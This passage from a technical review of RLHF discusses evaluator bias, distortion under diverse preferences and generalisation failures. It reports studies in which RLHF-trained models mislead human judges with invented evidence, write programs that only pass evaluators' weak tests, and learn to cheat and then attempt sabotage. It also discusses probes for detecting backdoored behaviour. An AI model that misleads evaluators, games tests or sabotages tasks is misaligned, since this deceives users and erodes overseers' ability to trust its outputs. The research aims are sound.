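A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. In four small simulated tests, Lang and colleagues built the beliefs into the reward model, and the agent learned the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF learned it in none. The fourth failed because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the reward model couldn't learn from comparisons how much the user would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted the same problem there. The method also requires a description of what each evaluator believes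 on seeing each log, which no developer of a commercial assistant has.

*RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the need for such a description. It simulates what happens after the user acts on an answer and then asks evaluators to judge the answer, rather than asking them to predict whether it will turn out well. It reports better results for users than training on immediate judgements. But an AI model produces the simulated outcomes, so the method depends on that model to predict consequences that the evaluator can't check. Its comparisons also use AI feedback in place of human judgement.

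### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Even an evaluator with access to everything may not have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF trains models to exploit this limit. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes per question and ten minutes per program.

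For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general votes on chatbot answers and the other on human judgements of arguments in the same kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest test cases. This imitated the evaluators in an earlier pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

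| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose after RLHF, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns use only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were often visibly inconsistent, and one began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more coherent and their invented evidence was more plausible. Wrong programs written after RLHF were more tangled but usually passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed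 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's own tests.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a while the standard demonstration that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check the argument against the text. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. A policy trained this way can learn to write convincing arguments without learning which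 answers are correct.

They first reproduced the original training result with the general reward model. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 so that the passage would fit, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages explain most of the improvement. However, even with shortened passages, accuracy no longer fell as the learned reward rose, so the shortening was not the only cause of the original pattern.

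This is strong evidence that the original question-answering experiment doesn't represent well-run RLHF, but weaker evidence that well-run RLHF doesn't mislead people, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Higher accuracy leaves fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones could still be more convincing than before. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user ratings. They question how much it happens when paid annotators provide the feedback.

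The original study's first author told them that hiding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. But those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. Without such help, the reward model is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' evaluator. It scores arguments without access to the facts, and training produces arguments that it scores highly. Surprisingly, the same arguments also fooled people who did have the passage, though the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long and hardly anyone could read that much in three minutes.

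Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them directly for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The rise in convincing errors therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### When the labellers want different things

Suppose an assistant can give answer A or answer B to a prompt. For 19% of users, A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0. For the other 81%, A has a value of 0 and B has a value of 0.1. The average value is therefore 0.19 for A and 0.081 for B. Suppose also that values lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a factor k.

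With k = 5, users in the first group choose A 99.3% of the time, and those in the second choose B 62% of the time. Overall, A wins 49.5% of comparisons, so a single reward model scores B slightly higher, and RLHF without a KL penalty would train the model to always answer with B. Users would then get less than half the average benefit they could have had.

One comparison gives little information about how much a person cares. The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but its preference moves the probability of a choice only about four times as far from 50%, because the logistic function σ flattens out.

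Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion, which is

(highest average benefit that any permitted policy achieves) / (average benefit of the trained policy)

in the worst case over all possible populations. In the example the ratio is 0.19/0.081, or about 2.3. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

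(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

even with comparisons from unlimited users. For k = 5 this limit is 2.5. If people were so inconsistent that even the largest possible difference in worth led them to the better answer only 95% of the time, k would be 2.9 and the limit 1.6.

One method reaches the limit. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward at all. It looks for a policy whose responses would win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. Let U be average benefit and p the probability that one policy's response beats another's. Because σ is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides,

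p(π beats π′) − ½ ≤ k · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)), where ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k

Let π′ be the policy with the highest average benefit. The Nash policy wins against it at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The ratio U(π′)/U(π) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at least about k for large k and at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 when k = 5. With a constraint on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially with k. The construction that shows this uses three responses, A, B and C. Take k = 10, and suppose that for 99.9% of users C is worth 1, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth nothing. For the other 0.1%, B is worth 1 and the others nothing. B then beats C in 10.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, mostly because of that 0.1%, while A beats C in only 6.2. If C is 2,000 times as common in the data as A or B, nearly everything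 the reward model learns about A and B comes from their rare wins against C. It therefore scores B above A, although about 73% of people would choose A if they compared the two directly.

This does no harm if the policy can answer with C. But if the reference model gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, a policy that has to stay close to the reference model can choose only between A and B. RLHF chooses B, with an average benefit of 0.001, when A would have given 0.1, so the distortion is about 100.

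In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the reference model produces. For RLHF with clipped rewards, and in a representative range of penalty strengths, they show that the distortion is of order k · B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is of order k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In the three-response construction, the reference model gives A about 1,000 times as often as the comparisons include it, so B is at least 6.9.

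The two results are consistent, because Gölz and colleagues said their construction relied on this mismatch and left the matched case open. Oko and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences don't usually make RLHF break down, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is reassuring for a developer whose labellers compare samples from the SFT model, as OpenAI's mostly did for InstructGPT, but less so for one who takes an open reward model from another project, as in *Rufus-Air*, because the comparisons used to train it may have come from very different models.

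Both analyses treat each prompt separately and assume that the reward model can give every response its own score. They therefore leave out errors in generalising between prompts, which could increase the loss. They also measure a policy only by its average benefit. In the first example, the policy with the highest average gives 81% of users nothing. Some people would call that unfair, even though the policy's distortion is 1, the lowest possible value.

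### Behaviour outside the training tasks

A reward affects training only through the responses it scores. Two policies that respond identically to every training prompt get identical rewards, even if one behaves terribly on other prompts. The generalisation experiments in the previous section tested whether skills carry over, but a policy may also have a skill and not use it.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that behaves this way. They wrote example answers for two characters. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. Both labels were attached to the same questions. After SFT on an equal mixture of these answers, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the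 other half.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Training had made the model reply as Alice every time, although it could still answer the questions with label B. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two kinds of task were different sets of questions instead of different labels.

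A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a policy is a mixture of fixed components with weights wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σ exp(ηⱼ), where component i earns an average reward rᵢ in training. If r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes each ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Components with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If two components i and j share the highest reward r_max, then

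d log(wᵢ/wⱼ)/dt = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (r_max − r̄)

so whichever was more common at the start pulls further ahead. Suppose that one component tries to give correct answers and another tries to please the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training prompts, both earn the same reward, and the one with the larger starting weight gains on the other. The reward can't tell them apart, so it can't reveal which motive the finished model has, if "motive" is the right word at all.

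In another experiment, each task was labelled with a year from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks but not on 2026 or 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. A developer who responds to new failures by retraining on recent tasks could therefore fix those failures without preventing later ones.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted these conditional policies deliberately, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like their examples. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere, but not how often this happens. The reward also came from an answer key instead of a model of human preferences, which makes little difference to the argument because the equations depend only on how much reward each component earns.

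In a less artificial case reported in 2025, Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from its own production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. More varied RLHF prompts were one of the remedies that worked. This looks much like prompt shift, except that a more accurate reward model would not have helped if RLHF never sampled the tasks on which the model misbehaved.

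Detecting such problems from a model's internal activations would help, because it wouldn't require finding a prompt that triggers them. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad behaviour in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs after a trigger. On models trained with ordinary RLHF, it did little better than chance at identifying incorrect programs. A probe that works on deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss errors that arise unintentionally. One possible explanation is that the RLHF models' activations contained no clear sign that the programs were wrong.

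### Whether imitation would be safer

Some alignment researchers would rather avoid RLHF and rely on models that only predict text. A pretrained model's probabilities estimate what a writer would say next. If its output is deceptive, it is predicting a deceptive writer, and the training loss does not reward biasing predictions towards some further goal. After RLHF, the probabilities are no longer predictions but reflect whatever earned a high score from a fairly small number of biased labellers, and nobody knows exactly what the model has learned to pursue. On this view, a developer should get useful work from a predictor by choosing what to condition it on, for example by asking it to continue a document written by a careful expert.

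Defenders of RLHF reply that comparing it with a pure predictor is unfair, because a pure predictor is much less useful. Once a developer fine-tunes the predictor on demonstrations, it no longer predicts ordinary text either, and many of the changes blamed on RLHF already appear at that stage. Conditioning can also bring back the same danger, because a request for "the action that leads to the most profit" selects actions by their consequences, just as a reward does. The defenders concede that RLHF has one distinctive risk, which is that it may find responses that earn high ratings by misleading or manipulating the raters.

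The formula for the optimal policy helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that evaluators approve of a response with probability a(y). Conditioning the reference model on approval gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · a(y)

which is also the optimal RLHF policy when the reward is log a(y) and β = 1. With a lower β, RLHF raises the approval probability to the power 1/β. Suppose that 5% of the reference model's answers are convincing but wrong, with 90% approval, and the other 95% are honest but hesitant, with 60% approval.

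| Method | Share of convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% |
| Conditioning on approval | 7% |
| RLHF with β = 0.1 | 75% |

So the risk depends more on how strongly the method selects for approval than on whether developers call it conditioning or reinforcement learning. Strong selection also makes RLHF useful when the evaluators are right, as in the earlier example where it raised the share of good answers from 70% to 99%. Weaker selection reduces both this benefit and the harm from evaluators' mistakes.

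Imitation has the advantage that it doesn't search for answers that fool people, but it reproduces the demonstrators' errors and can train a model to state facts it hasn't learned. It also doesn't determine how the model behaves outside the training data. SFT on written examples produced both Alice and Bob, and reinforcement learning only chose between them.

A fair test would compare an imitation-trained model with an equally useful RLHF model and count how often each misled its evaluators or misbehaved on unfamiliar tasks. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment can't serve as that test, because its shortened passages left RLHF little chance to make the model more accurate.
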